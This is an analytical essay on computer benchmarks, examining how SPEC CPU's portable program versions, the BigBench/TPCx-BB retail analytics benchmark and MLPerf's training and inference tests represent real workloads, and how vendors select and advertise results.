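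SQLite sped up because SPEC replaced *long double*, a C number type whose precision depends on the platform, with the ordinary *double*. SPEC made the change for portability and fairness. Arm processors running Linux handle *long double* in software. On the input responsible for most of the gap, one multiplication routine took 43% of the original program's running time. Intel and AMD processors running Linux do this arithmetic in hardware, so the same change should help them far less. The change therefore hides a handicap that Arm machines have when they run the original program on this kind of data.

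Stockfish and astcenc lost the most speed, in both cases because their intrinsics were removed. Stockfish uses a small neural network to judge chess positions. The function that evaluates this network took 77% less time in the original than in SPEC's version, because programmers had written the original with instructions suited to the processor.

### What the study can tell a buyer

In a comparison of machines, the size of these gaps matters less than whether they are the same on every machine. SPEC scores each machine relative to a reference machine, so a change that slowed Stockfish by the same proportion on all of them would cancel out. Measurements on a single machine cannot show whether the gaps vary, and Al-Otoom and Madhav warn that another platform may even give opposite results.

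Tests on other machines suggest that the slowdown varies. On the Intel processor, jia.je timed SPEC's Stockfish on an input that relies on the neural network. Compiled with GCC 14 at the standard optimisation level, it took 77 seconds. Allowing GCC 14 to use every instruction that the processor supports cut this to 32 seconds, because the compiler then found a suitable instruction for the network without intrinsics. Switching to GCC 15 instead cut the time to 49 seconds. Allowing all supported instructions also helps on Apple's M2 but makes no difference on the M1, which lacks the equivalent instruction.

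Al-Otoom and Madhav compiled only at the standard level, so their figure of 0.615 probably overstates what Stockfish loses when a tester tunes the compiler for the machine. The loss for astcenc may also depend on the compiler. In jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* (2026), SPEC's version ran 31% faster when compiled with LLVM 22 than with GCC 14, because GCC turned code designed to process four numbers at once into code that handled them one at a time. Astcenc may also lose more on Intel machines than on Arm ones, because SPEC disabled the original's mode for processing eight numbers at once on processors that allow it, and Arm's standard vector instructions handle only four such numbers anyway.

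The gaps also tend to disappear in the overall score. Averaging the 14 integer ratios by SPEC's usual method gives 1.01 for one copy, because SQLite's gain offsets most of Stockfish's loss, and 1.08 for 192 copies. There is no reason to expect the same offset on a machine where SQLite gains nothing, and the average is a poor guide for somebody who mainly runs chess engines.

Al-Otoom and Madhav also have a stake in the result, since both work for Ampere, which made the test machine, and Madhav led the paper that presented the suite. They conclude that the gaps are a consequence of SPEC's principles and "not evidence of a flaw", but their measurements do not establish that. Knowing why Stockfish runs at 0.615 of its original speed does not make SPEC's version a better guide to how Stockfish will run. The individual ratios deserve more trust than the conclusion, because the two report the unflattering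 ones and traced each large gap to a cause. The GCC comparison is looser than the rest. They used a ready-made compiler package from Ubuntu instead of SPEC's starting code, so differences in how Ubuntu built it could account for part of that gap.

The count of 16 out of 23 also makes the overall picture look better than it is, because it leaves out three programs. Two of them, fotonik3d and lbm, had no public original to test. The third, Marian, translates between human languages with a neural network and is perhaps the most altered program in the set. Al-Otoom and Madhav left it out because SPEC had modified it so heavily that it bears little resemblance to the original, which does not build on Arm.

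Because both versions ran the same inputs, the experiment tests only SPEC's changes to the code. SPEC's version of SQLite could have matched the original perfectly while running queries that no real business would send. Equal speed is also weaker evidence than equal behaviour, since two versions can take the same time even if one mostly waits for memory and the other mostly calculates. A processor with a larger cache would then affect them differently.

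### Programs that did not survive adaptation

The committee rejected some programs because adaptation changed them too much. The best-known are llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary processors, and whisper.cpp, which transcribes speech. Both got far into the evaluation because the committee considered their field important. In real use, they depend on intrinsics for their neural-network arithmetic. Once the committee had restricted them to portable C++, each spent 95% of its running time in a single inefficient loop, so a designer who tuned a processor for them would have been speeding up code that almost nobody runs. Madhav and colleagues report that the portable versions were uncharacteristically compute-bound, with far fewer misses per thousand instructions than the versions people use.

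Llama.cpp's answers were also hard to check. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each choice on the tokens before it. If a rounding difference changes one token, everything after it can change too, so two machines can both run correctly and still produce different texts of different lengths. The committee tried "inference on rails", which meant recording a sequence of tokens in advance and feeding it to the model during the run, whatever the model would have chosen. This gave every machine the same text to process but made the program even less like real use, and the committee dropped both programs.

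Most cryptography software proved unsuitable for much the same reason. The software that encrypts web traffic and disks relies on hand-tuned assembly and special instructions, so a portable version would have been a poor proxy. The suite does include sealcrypto, which computes on encrypted data, because the committee expects its underlying mathematics to stay relevant to general-purpose processors. The AV1 video codec and the Opus audio codec also relied too heavily on assembly to work as benchmarks without it.

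Each of these decisions is sensible, but it is hard to find a consistent limit behind them. SPEC kept Marian, which is also a neural network for language, despite changes too drastic to allow a comparison. SPEC also kept Stockfish, although jia.je found that the portable version spent 81% of its time evaluating the neural network on one input. Stockfish does have another input that uses no neural network. Madhav and colleagues give no figure for how far a program may differ from its original before they reject it. Al-Otoom and Madhav suggest that future committees could use their method to help decide, which would be a clear improvement if the committee also set the limit before seeing the results.

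There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the portable versions. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who submitted Stockfish to SPEC, expects its inclusion to push compiler writers to handle simple neural-network loops better, which he says will help much more software than chess engines. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's view that optimising llama.cpp's portable loop would be worthless. Who is right depends on who runs such loops. Better compilers would help the many projects that lack the resources to write separate code for each processor, but they would do little for llama.cpp, whose developers have already written that code.

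The suite's long life makes this conflict hard to avoid. SPEC CPU2000 was still in use 25 years after its release, particularly for embedded systems, and assembly written for the processors of 2000 would have been useless on many of the machines people later tested with it. Portable code keeps working on new machines, but it is less like the code people run in fields that depend more on special instructions. SPEC lost some of the most heavily used software in the world this way.

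The committee is considering adding optional libraries written for particular architectures to future suites, alongside a generic version that any machine can run. A test based on llama.cpp could then use each processor's own fast routines, as its users do. The score would partly measure the effort put into each library, a problem that led NASA's researchers to ban most assembly language from their benchmarks in 1991. Buyers might accept that, since they will run those libraries too, and MLPerf already lets submitters optimise their own code. However, the libraries would not help tests meet the equal-work rule, because routines that round differently would still make a language model generate different texts.

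## Building a workload from a business scenario: BigBench

*Bigbench* (Ghazal, Rabl and colleagues, 2013) starts from an imaginary retailer with shops and a website and asks what its analysts would want to know, whereas SPEC's committee started with finished programs. The paper proposes a model of the data the retailer collects, a program to generate that data, and a set of questions, or queries, for a computer system to answer from it.

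BigBench grew out of a 2012 workshop, when "big data" was a young field with many competing systems and few established applications from which to build a benchmark. Rabl, Frank and colleagues note in *The Vision of BigBench 2.0* (2015) that many existing benchmarks were small tests of sorting, counting or file operations, which reveal little about how a system handles a whole job. Companies also rarely publish their sales records, so inventing a company was a practical way to get both data and a workload.

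A scenario also gives the benchmark a fairly definite target, which SPEC CPU lacks. "The analysis that a large retailer does" is much narrower than "general-purpose computing", and someone with access to a real retailer could check the benchmark against that retailer's analysis. But BigBench is still a proxy in Zhan's sense.

### The retailer's data

The retailer has three kinds of data. The structured data is in database tables of sales, returns, stock, customers and competitors' prices. The designers based most of these tables on TPC-DS, an older benchmark for business reporting from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that sets database benchmarks. They added a log of customers' clicks on the website, which they call semi-structured, and written product reviews, which are unstructured.

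The click log is more structured than its label suggests. TPC (2022) explains in the benchmark's specification that real systems typically convert a web server's log into a table, so the generator produces that table directly "to ease testing". The benchmark therefore leaves out the conversion, which a real retailer has to do.

All the data is synthetic. A program called the Parallel Data Generation Framework fills the tables according to written rules, and the tester chooses a scale factor, roughly the number of gigabytes to produce. Official results may use any of seven scale factors, from 1,000 (about a terabyte) to 1,000,000 (about a petabyte). The generator can therefore produce enough data to fill clusters of very different sizes, which a fixed sample of one company's records could not.

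The rules determine what kind of retailer the benchmark models. At scale factor 1,000, the click log makes up 41% of the data, reviews 0.3%, and ordinary tables the remaining 59%. Yet TPC introduces the data model by saying that structured data makes up only 20% of the data available. A retailer's share may well be higher, but the mix looks like a design choice rather than a measurement.

The way the data grows is also artificial. Between the smallest and largest official scale factors, the store-sales table grows about 1,150 times and the customer table only 32 times, so each customer has about 36 times as much sales data on average. A real chain that grew a thousandfold would presumably get most of its growth from new customers. At the largest scale, any query that gathers each customer's purchases must therefore process much longer histories than a real chain of that size would probably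 have.

### From a business question to a query

Rabl and colleagues explain that BigBench's designers took ten of its 30 queries from TPC-DS and wrote the other 20 after studying customers' workloads and a 2011 McKinsey report on business uses of big data. Eighteen queries work mainly on structured data, seven on clicks and five on reviews. Fourteen need only a database query language, and the others use machine learning, natural language processing or custom programs.

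Query 1 starts from a familiar question in retailing: which products do customers buy together in certain stores? A shop might use the answer to arrange its shelves or plan a promotion. Gowda and Rabl (2016), in *From BigBench to TPC-xBB*, give code for the query, which works in these steps:

1. Take the sales records for the chosen stores and keep the order number and product number from each.
2. Bring together all the records with the same order number, so that each group is one customer's basket.
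3. Pass each basket to a small Java program that lists the pairs of products in it. A basket of bread, butter and jam gives three pairs.
4. Count how often each pair occurs across all baskets.
5. Discard pairs that occur fewer than 50 times, and sort the rest.

The designers looked at customers' workloads and market research, which is decent evidence that retailers ask this kind of question. The details, such as the threshold of 50 and the decision to make finding pairs of products one query out of 30, are matters of judgement. TPC's website describes the set as "30 frequently performed analytical queries", but Rabl and colleagues give no figures for how often any company runs them. McKinsey's report could show that a use of data exists or is valuable, but designing a representative benchmark also requires knowing how much computing time companies spend on it.

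The distribution of synthetic data also affects how hard Query 1 is. A hundred purchases spread over ten baskets of ten products make 450 pairs. If one basket holds 55 products and the other nine hold five each, the same hundred purchases make 1,575 pairs. The sales table is the same size, but there are three and a half times as many pairs to count, and most of them come from a single basket that one processor core may have to handle alone. If real baskets are more uneven than the generated ones, Query 1 will be easier than the real problem.

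The generated data also needs realistic correlations between products. Real customers buy tents and sleeping bags together, so some pairs turn up far more often than they would by chance. A generator that picked products independently would spread the counts more evenly and change how many pairs pass the threshold. Rabl and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, listing among the challenges for a second version that the data will need more patterns for machine learning to find. Missing patterns would distort a speed test less when an algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds, because it then does much the same work whether or not there is anything to find.

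### The TPC standard

A TPC subcommittee approved version 1.0 of the benchmark as TPCx-BB in February 2016. TPC supplies a kit containing the data generator, the queries and the software that runs and times them, and anyone publishing a result must use it. Testers may adjust settings and adapt scripts to their platform but may not change the kit's Java code. A company that wants to run the benchmark on an unsupported system must propose the necessary changes to the subcommittee, whose formal reviews take six weeks or more.

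If the written specification and the kit disagree, the kit prevails. In 2020, for example, TPC replaced the specification's list of query parameters with the kit's version, which changed the product category in Query 5 from books to films and television. Under NASA's "paper and pencil" approach, by contrast, the written specification prevails.

A test begins with a trial on one gigabyte of data, in which the system's answers must match reference answers, with a 1% tolerance for some numerical results. In the scored runs, the kit checks only that output exists, so it could miss an error that appears only at ten terabytes.

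Each scored run has three parts. The load test measures how long the system takes to load the data into its database. The power test runs the 30 queries one after another. The throughput test runs at least two streams at once, each containing all 30 queries in a different order, to imitate several analysts sharing the system. The tester runs the sequence twice and reports the lower score.

The score is called BBQpm, for BigBench queries per minute:

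BBQpm = (SF × 60 × M) / (T_LD + √(T_PT × T_TT))

SF is the scale factor and M is the number of queries, 30. T_LD is a tenth of the loading time in seconds. T_PT is 30 times the geometric mean (the 30th root of the product) of the query times in the power test. T_TT is the length of the throughput test divided by the number of streams.

Dell Technologies published the timings behind a 2023 result for an 11-server cluster at scale factor 10,000. Loading took 1,038 seconds, so T_LD is 103.8. The geometric mean of the query times was 149.5 seconds, which makes T_PT 4,485.9. Twelve streams finished in 40,250.6 seconds, so T_TT is 3,354.2. The square root of T_PT × T_TT is 3,879.0, and adding T_LD gives 3,982.8. Dividing 18,000,000 (10,000 × 60 × 30) by 3,982.8 gives 4,519.4, the published score.

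In the throughput test, the cluster completed 360 queries in about 671 minutes, or one every 112 seconds. Its score was 4,519, which Dell describes as an indication of how many queries the system can handle every minute. The score is far higher than the measured rate because the formula multiplies by the scale factor. TPC discourages comparing results at different scale factors, since larger volumes of data pose substantially different computational problems.

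### What the queries do to a machine

Richins, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) report the most detailed measurements in *Amdahl's Law in Big Data Analytics*. They ran the benchmark at scale factor 1,000 on a cluster with three worker servers, each with an 18-core Intel processor, and read the processors' hardware counters. The table shows the lowest and highest values among the 30 queries when each ran alone, and the values when four streams ran together.

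| Measure | Lowest query | Highest query | Four streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cycles per instruction | 0.757 (Query 2) | 1.99 (Query 9) | 1.0 |
| Misses in the last-level cache, per thousand instructions | 0.674 (Query 3) | 3.73 (Query 6) | 1.1 |
| Memory traffic, megabytes per second | 2,560 (Query 19) | 25,600 (Query 6) | about 10,300 |
| Disk and network traffic, megabytes per second | 7.75 (Query 5) | 274 (Query 16) | about 95 |
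| Share of processor capacity in use | 15.7% (Query 19) | 81.3% (Query 9) | about 82% |

The queries differ widely, which supports the designers' decision to write 30 of them rather than a few. The averages in the last column don't show this variation. A cluster with old spinning disks might handle the average traffic but still slow down badly on Query 16.

Richins and colleagues were more surprised that about half the queries used less than 56% of the available processor capacity when run alone, because engineers generally expected big data work to divide easily among many cores. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much extra cores can speed it up. If that part is 10% of the job, 36 cores will finish only 8 times as fast as one, because the 10% takes as long as before.

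They then measured the effect on running times on a larger, more carefully tuned cluster with eight workers, using three times as much data. Doubling the number of active cores per worker from 9 to 18 cut the running time of Query 17 by only about 10%. Raising the clock speed by half, from 1.2 to 1.8 gigahertz, cut it by about a third. Query 6 used the cores well at first but ended with a long "tail" in which little work remained. Extra cores hardly shortened the tail, but raising the clock speed from 1.2 to 2.3 gigahertz cut it from 126 seconds to 78.

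Richins and colleagues conclude that big data systems need fast individual cores as well as many of them. They propose gathering scattered work onto fewer cores so that the processor can run those cores faster, and estimate speedups of 4.7% to 19.7%, depending on the query. These estimates come mostly from a model that assumes a change to Intel's processors. Intel wrote the implementation they tested, and Richins and Ahmed did most of the work while at Intel.

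The measurements describe this kit on these clusters convincingly, but they are weaker evidence about big data analytics in general. All five queries that work mainly on product reviews used less than 40% of the processors' capacity. Richins and colleagues say that one of them, Query 10, naturally lacks parallelism, but a computer can usually analyse one review without waiting for another, so the work ought to divide well. Part of the explanation may be the small size of the reviews table, which held only 3 of the 923 gigabytes. Hadoop, the software that spreads the work over the cluster, divides a job by cutting its input into chunks, and such a small table may have produced too few chunks to occupy every core.

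A further test is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. When Richins and colleagues tripled the scale factor, which only doubles the reviews table, the least parallel queries improved most, but less than in proportion to the data. If the table's size is the cause, some of the idle capacity comes from a decision about how many reviews a fictional retailer has. It cannot explain all of the idle capacity, because Query 17 also left most of the capacity idle and does not work mainly on reviews.

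Comparing the result with measurements from a real company would be a stronger test. The closest Richins and colleagues come is a comparison with Kanev and colleagues' profile of Google's data centres. Processors in Google's machines were short of instructions to execute in 15–30% of cycles, compared with 12–16% for the BigBench queries. Richins and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because Google's machines also run many things besides analytics. That is plausible, but it means the comparison can't show whether BigBench behaves like a retailer's analytics.

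### Is one retailer enough?

A bank looking for fraud or a hospital studying patient records might use some of the same operations as the retailer, but in different proportions and on differently shaped data. TPC warns that the relative performance of systems may not hold for other workloads, and advises against extrapolating results to other environments.

The scenario leaves gaps even within retailing. Rabl and colleagues report that a major criticism of BigBench was its lack of graph analysis, which studies networks such as links between customers. BigBench also processes its data in large batches, whereas an online shop must handle clicks as they arrive. The designers proposed BigBench 2.0, which would add graphs, live streams of clicks, images, audio, and simple lookups of individual records within the same retail scenario. They expected difficulties because some users already needed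 several days to run the benchmark on terabytes of data, and one type of work could easily dominate the others. Nothing in the standard's revision history up to 2025 suggests that TPC adopted the plan.

Some critics thought the benchmark already combined too much. When TPC launched it, TDWI (2016), a publisher on data management, quoted Madsen, an analyst at Third Nature, who found it "hard to imagine a context where it's applicable". He argued that there should be two benchmarks because buyers were choosing one engine for database queries and another for advanced analytics. This is a good objection to the single score, but it is weaker against the suite because TPC requires testers to publish the time of every query, so a buyer who needs only database queries can look at those times.

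BigDataBench, introduced in 2014 by Zhan and others, covers a broader area than BigBench and consists largely of small tasks, such as sorting, searching text and grouping similar items. Richins and colleagues prefer BigBench because small tasks don't capture how a real job combines several operations, and because they found BigDataBench much harder to set up. But a benchmark built on a business scenario is difficult to adapt. A hospital could pick the BigDataBench tasks that resemble its own work, but it can do little with a BigBench query about grocery baskets except hope that its own queries place similar demands on the machine.

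The kit further narrows the range of systems that can be tested. In the talk *Towards a Comprehensive End-to-End Benchmark for Big Data*, Rabl (2015) described BigBench as "framework agnostic", meaning that any suitable software could answer its questions. TPC now describes the standard as a test of Hadoop-based systems. The subcommittee has added support for other platforms, including Alibaba's MaxCompute, but someone must have a reason to do the work for each addition. A company choosing between Hadoop and a very different platform may find that only one of them can produce a score.

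For machine learning, Rabl and colleagues proposed that version 2.0 should ask for a clustering of the data with a minimum accuracy, instead of prescribing the k-means algorithm. This would make BigBench more like the problem-based suites and let a system benefit from a better algorithm. The current standard stays closer to the original. For TPC to treat results from a new machine-learning library as comparable with those from the old one, the new library should use similar parameters and must be at least as accurate.

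### Maintained but little used

TPC still maintains TPCx-BB and does not list it as obsolete. The latest revision, TPC (2025), appeared in June 2025 and added support for version 3 of Spark, a widely used data-processing engine, to the five machine-learning queries.

However, companies have nearly stopped publishing results. TPC's full list in July 2026 held 25, the first from March 2016 and the last from May 2024. All came from companies that sell servers, cloud services or data software, and Alibaba submitted nine. The list doesn't include private tests, and Rabl and colleagues said in 2015 that BigBench was widely used. But a buyer comparing current products in 2026 has almost no published results to use. Results expire after three years, and by 18 November 2026 TPC listed only one as current, for a 22-server cluster from InspurCloud. It expires in May 2027.

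## Fixing the task and the required quality: MLPerf

Researchers from companies and universities started MLPerf in 2018. MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium, now manages it and has separate benchmarks for training models and for running them. For each test, MLCommons fixes a model, a data set and a quality target, which is the accuracy a system must reach for its speed to count. It also publishes a reference implementation, which submitters may rewrite to suit their hardware.

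MLPerf gives submitters more freedom than SPEC or TPC gives testers, but less than NASA gave with its paper-and-pencil problems. SPEC had to strip the specialised routines from llama.cpp, but MLPerf submitters write such routines or take them from the chip's maker, so a test can use the software people would really run on that chip. Some of Zhan's instantiation bias remains, because everyone has to run the same model. If a chip is better suited to another neural network that would do the job equally well, MLPerf's main results won't show it.

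### Why speed alone misleads

To train a neural network, a computer runs a batch of examples through it, measures the errors, adjusts the numbers in the network, called weights, and moves on to the next batch. Larger batches keep more processors busy, so the machine gets through more examples per second. But it adjusts the weights less often, and may need more passes through the data to reach the same accuracy. MLPerf's founders reported in 2019 that an image classifier called ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes with batches of 4,000 pictures and more than 80 with batches of 16,000. A machine that processed pictures 20% faster with the larger batches would therefore have finished later than with the smaller ones.

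Lower precision creates a similar problem. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 takes a quarter of the memory and speeds up the arithmetic, but it rounds the weights more coarsely, and too much rounding makes a model worse. AMD (2026) trained language models with a 4-bit method for the June 2026 round of MLPerf. Submitters can try such methods because a result is valid only if the model meets the quality target.

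Companies that sell access to models have the same temptation, and they don't have to meet a quality target. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 online services that run open models. 24 of them scored statistically below a copy of the same model that Artificial Analysis ran itself. Some causes are bugs, and others are deliberate savings, such as lower precision and caps on answer length. A buyer who compared only speeds could easily have chosen one of the 24.

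However, submitters get no credit for exceeding the quality target, so they have an incentive to trade accuracy for speed until they barely meet it. For an early object-detection test, MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the target as 99% of the full-precision model's accuracy. Users who care about the last 1% may have to run their model more slowly than the submitters did.

### Training: time to reach the target

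MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* defines the measure as how fast a system can train a model to the target quality. The time depends partly on chance, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same machine may need more passes through the data on one run than on the next. MLPerf's original rules therefore required five runs for image tasks and ten for the others, and averaged the times after dropping the fastest and slowest runs. If five runs take 10.0, 10.4, 10.6, 11.0 and 14.0 minutes, the score is 10.7 minutes, whereas a plain average would be 11.2. The founders expected most repeated results from one system to agree within 5% on image tasks and 10% on others, so a lead of a few per cent could still be chance.

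In the June 2026 round, the chipmaker NVIDIA trained the 671-billion-parameter language model DeepSeek-V3 to the target quality in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 276 GPU-hours. Training a model of that size in full takes weeks on thousands of GPUs. The benchmark covers a small part of that training, which is enough to show how fast the chips calculate and exchange data. It can't show much about the hardware failures that interrupt long runs, because few failures happen in two minutes.

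NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system trained the same model in 16 minutes with 256 GPUs and in about four minutes with 1,024, according to Koparkar (2026) in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. Quadrupling the number of GPUs made training almost four times as fast, so the GPUs lost little time waiting for one another at that scale.

### Inference: how the requests arrive

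Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. MLPerf Inference uses a program called the load generator in place of users. It sends requests to the system under test in one of several patterns, called scenarios, and records when each answer comes back.

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Score | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All are available at the start | Throughput | Processing a stack of documents overnight |
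| Server | At random intervals | Throughput within limits on response time | A service with many users |
| Interactive | At random intervals | Throughput within stricter limits | Chat or coding assistance |
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the last has finished | Time per request | One person using one device |

For language models, the limits cover the wait for the first token and the rate of later tokens. According to NVIDIA, the interactive test for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, requires five times the token rate of the server test and allows about three-quarters as much time for the first token.

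These limits can reverse the ranking of two machines. Suppose machine A takes 75 milliseconds to produce the next token for 900 requests at once, which is 12,000 tokens a second. Machine B takes 100 milliseconds for the same number, or 9,000 tokens a second, so A wins offline. If every user must receive 25 tokens a second, each round of tokens must finish within 40 milliseconds, so both machines have to handle fewer requests at a time. A spends 30 milliseconds of every round loading the model's weights from memory, however few requests there are. That leaves time for only 200 requests, or 5,000 tokens a second. B needs only 10 milliseconds for loading, so it handles 300 requests and produces 7,500 tokens a second.

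A milder reversal occurred in the April 2026 round, Inference v6.0. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* gives AMD's comparison of eight-GPU machines running Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. AMD's MI355X chips reached 92% of the throughput of NVIDIA's B300 chips offline and 93% in the server scenario, but 104% in the interactive one. On these figures, the B300 is the better choice for summarising documents overnight, while the MI355X might be better for a chat service. But the interactive lead is small. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* notes that other companies' results on AMD chips fell within 4% of AMD's own, so results from different teams using the same chips can differ by about as much as AMD's lead.

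### What submitters may change

In the closed division, every submitter must use the same model as the reference implementation. In the open division, they may use another model or retrain it. Only the closed results are meant for comparing vendors. Submitters in the closed division can still write faster routines, divide the work differently among chips and lower the precision, as long as accuracy stays above the target.

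MLPerf's original rules banned reusing a saved answer when a request was repeated. The load generator draws its requests from a fixed data set and may repeat them much more often than real users would, so saved answers would have made a system look unrealistically fast. Other rules have loosened as practice has changed. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the September 2026 round allowed speculative decoding in two interactive tests. With this technique, the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them all in one pass through the model.

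AMD entered its first 4-bit inference results in the open division in 2025 and maintains that they also satisfied every rule of the closed division. Such claims warrant caution because reviewers hold open entries to looser rules.

Before MLCommons publishes a round, submitters examine one another's code and records and can object to what they find, so competitors check one another's work, as they do at SPEC. The review doesn't cover the vendors' descriptions of their own results. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) collects these descriptions, each about 300 words long, and warns that they do not reflect MLCommons' views.

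Each result also has a label for the system's availability. "Available" means customers can buy or rent the system now, and "preview" means they should be able to by the next round. A third label covers research and internal systems, which customers may never be able to buy.

### How tests enter and leave

Five of the eleven data-centre tests in Inference v6.0 were new or updated, according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* by Kanter (2026), the head of MLPerf. Four were new: OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-120B, a model that interprets images as well as text, a text-to-video model, and DLRMv3, which recommends products or posts and replaced an older recommendation model. The fifth was the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1. By comparison, SPEC's last two editions were nine years apart.

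Task forces drawn from member organisations build the tests. NVIDIA employees chaired or co-chaired the task forces for four of these five tests, and only NVIDIA's platform had results on all five. Its engineers may have benefited from knowing the tests early, although a company with so many engineers might have entered all five anyway. Customers also have more influence on MLPerf than on SPEC. A Meta employee led the work on the recommendation test, and the online-shopping company Shopify supplied the data for the image test. Both companies run such models for their own users.

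Old tests can stay popular. Llama 2 70B dates from 2023 but still had the most entries in v6.0, with as many as 24 submissions. Companies already have well-tuned code for it, and its results allow comparisons with older chips. But this means buyers get the widest choice of comparable results on a model that few of them would now choose.

Inference v6.1 followed on 16 September 2026, with a record 30 organisations. One of its new tests times a whole system for answering questions from a collection of documents. The reference version uses five models, including one that turns text into numbers for searching and another that re-ranks the passages found. A test of a single model would miss delays in the rest of the system. Another new test runs a coding agent on a small local machine.

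MLCommons (2026) added two benchmarks in June, in Training v6.0. The latest round, v6.1, appeared on 16 November 2026 and includes a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after its main training.

### Who enters, and what they advertise

Submitting to MLPerf is voluntary, and submitters can choose their tests. AMD entered neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the image test in v6.0. An AMD representative said the company intended to submit DeepSeek results later, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. It did so in v6.1, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD led both the offline and server scenarios with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while NVIDIA's clusters had 288. AMD's total would matter to someone who needs as much capacity as possible, but it doesn't establish that AMD's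 chips are faster.

Google left its newest chip, Ironwood, out of Inference v6.0. It did publish ten results in November's training round, some on Ironwood and some on NVIDIA chips (Google, 2026). A missing result doesn't prove that a chip is slow, since the company may need its engineers for other work. But vendors can run the tests privately and publish only the flattering results, so the published results are probably a favourable sample.

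Companies also count and quote their results selectively. NVIDIA claims 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. Such a count means little when rivals did not enter. NVIDIA's platform was the only one entered in the DeepSeek-R1 test when it first appeared in 2025. In the interactive scenario in April 2026, every participant again used NVIDIA hardware, although Kanter praised the "robust participation".

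In April, NVIDIA advertised its totals for up to 288 GPUs, AMD compared eight-GPU machines, and Intel promoted workstation cards. All three could claim success because they were highlighting different kinds of system. Buyers can partly avoid this problem by choosing the scenario and machine size before looking at the results, and by asking vendors about missing entries.

### A 2.77-fold gain from software

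NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a system with 72 GPUs, first appeared in MLPerf results for DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025. Six months later, a result submitted by the cloud company Nebius on the same kind of hardware had 2.77 times the throughput per GPU in the server scenario. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to software. The gains were uneven in NVIDIA's figures for two models.

| Test | September 2025, tokens per second per GPU | April 2026, tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
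|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

In 2025 the system lost half of its offline throughput on DeepSeek-R1 when it had to meet the server scenario's limits. By April 2026 it lost only 18%. The 2.77-fold gain therefore combines a 1.68-fold improvement in raw throughput with a 1.65-fold improvement from losing less throughput to the limits. The second improvement depends on having requests and limits like MLPerf's, so a company that processes documents overnight would not benefit from it.

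The starting point also matters, because the 2025 results were NVIDIA's first attempt at a new test and its engineers had presumably not had time to find all the easy improvements. Llama 3.1 405B was already more than a year old by then, and its gains were much smaller. Part of the difference may come from model design, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only a portion of its weights for each token, which gives engineers more ways to divide the work.

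Good evidence suggests that the progress extends beyond the benchmark. The changes included faster routines and a better balance of work between GPUs, which should help anyone who serves a similar model on a similar machine. The main software is open source, and a company other than NVIDIA achieved the result. But NVIDIA concludes that the cost per token fell by more than 60%, which would be true only for a customer who began with the efficiency of NVIDIA's first entry and ended with that of Nebius's tuned entry. For most customers, the gains on Llama, a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, are a safer guess. A better test would run the old and new software with default settings on requests that the engineers had never seen.

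Few customers have staff who can tune a system as well as MLPerf's submitters do. Digital Matters warns that a rented machine will run on default settings unless somebody tunes it. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, considers MLPerf reliable for comparing GPUs but unreliable for predicting a customer's throughput without adjustments. Some submitters make it easier for customers to match their results. Red Hat, for example, published the materials for repeating its v6.0 results.

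Even experts may not get the full speed out of their systems. NVIDIA's best server result for GPT-OSS-120B in v6.0 was 1,096,770 tokens a second, about 5% above its best offline result. The offline test has no limits on response time, so a system should be at least as fast there as in the server test. The two results therefore either came from different machines or reflect different amounts of tuning.

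Scores also go out of date quickly. Software updates raised NVIDIA's scores by up to another factor of 1.6 between April and September 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The difference between one machine's April score and another's September score may therefore be mostly due to the age of the software.

### Real traffic and long agent sessions

Most MLPerf Inference tests send unrelated requests. By contrast, a coding agent uses a language model to write code, run tools and read the results over many steps. At each step it sends the model the whole conversation so far plus a little new text. A server can save its calculations for the earlier text and process only the new text, a technique called prefix caching.

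Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that in agent traffic the server can find more than 95% of the input in its cache. It then has little new input to process, but must store and move a great deal of saved data. A machine with fast arithmetic and little memory could therefore do well on unrelated requests but badly on agent traffic. They write that agent sessions now dominate the traffic of working AI services, so leaving them out is a serious gap in the older tests.

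AgentX is part of InferenceX, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in 2025 as InferenceMAX. SemiAnalysis reruns its tests as software changes instead of waiting for a twice-yearly round. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes how SemiAnalysis built its requests from sessions volunteered by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The firm removed the text of the prompts and code but kept the length of each request, the amount of repeated text, the timing and the points where an agent started helpers.

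This is much closer to sampling real use than choosing a public data set, though volunteers may not be typical users. Removing the text protects their privacy, but it also means the replay cannot be used to check whether a faster system still gives correct answers. The sessions also come from Claude, a proprietary model, while the benchmark runs open models such as DeepSeek's. Another model would have written answers of different lengths and called different tools.

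MLPerf has difficulty covering proprietary models because competing vendors can run a model only if they can obtain its weights. Its results are most useful to companies that run open models themselves. Customers of a proprietary service have to assume that its model makes similar demands on a machine to the benchmark's models, and outsiders can't check this assumption.

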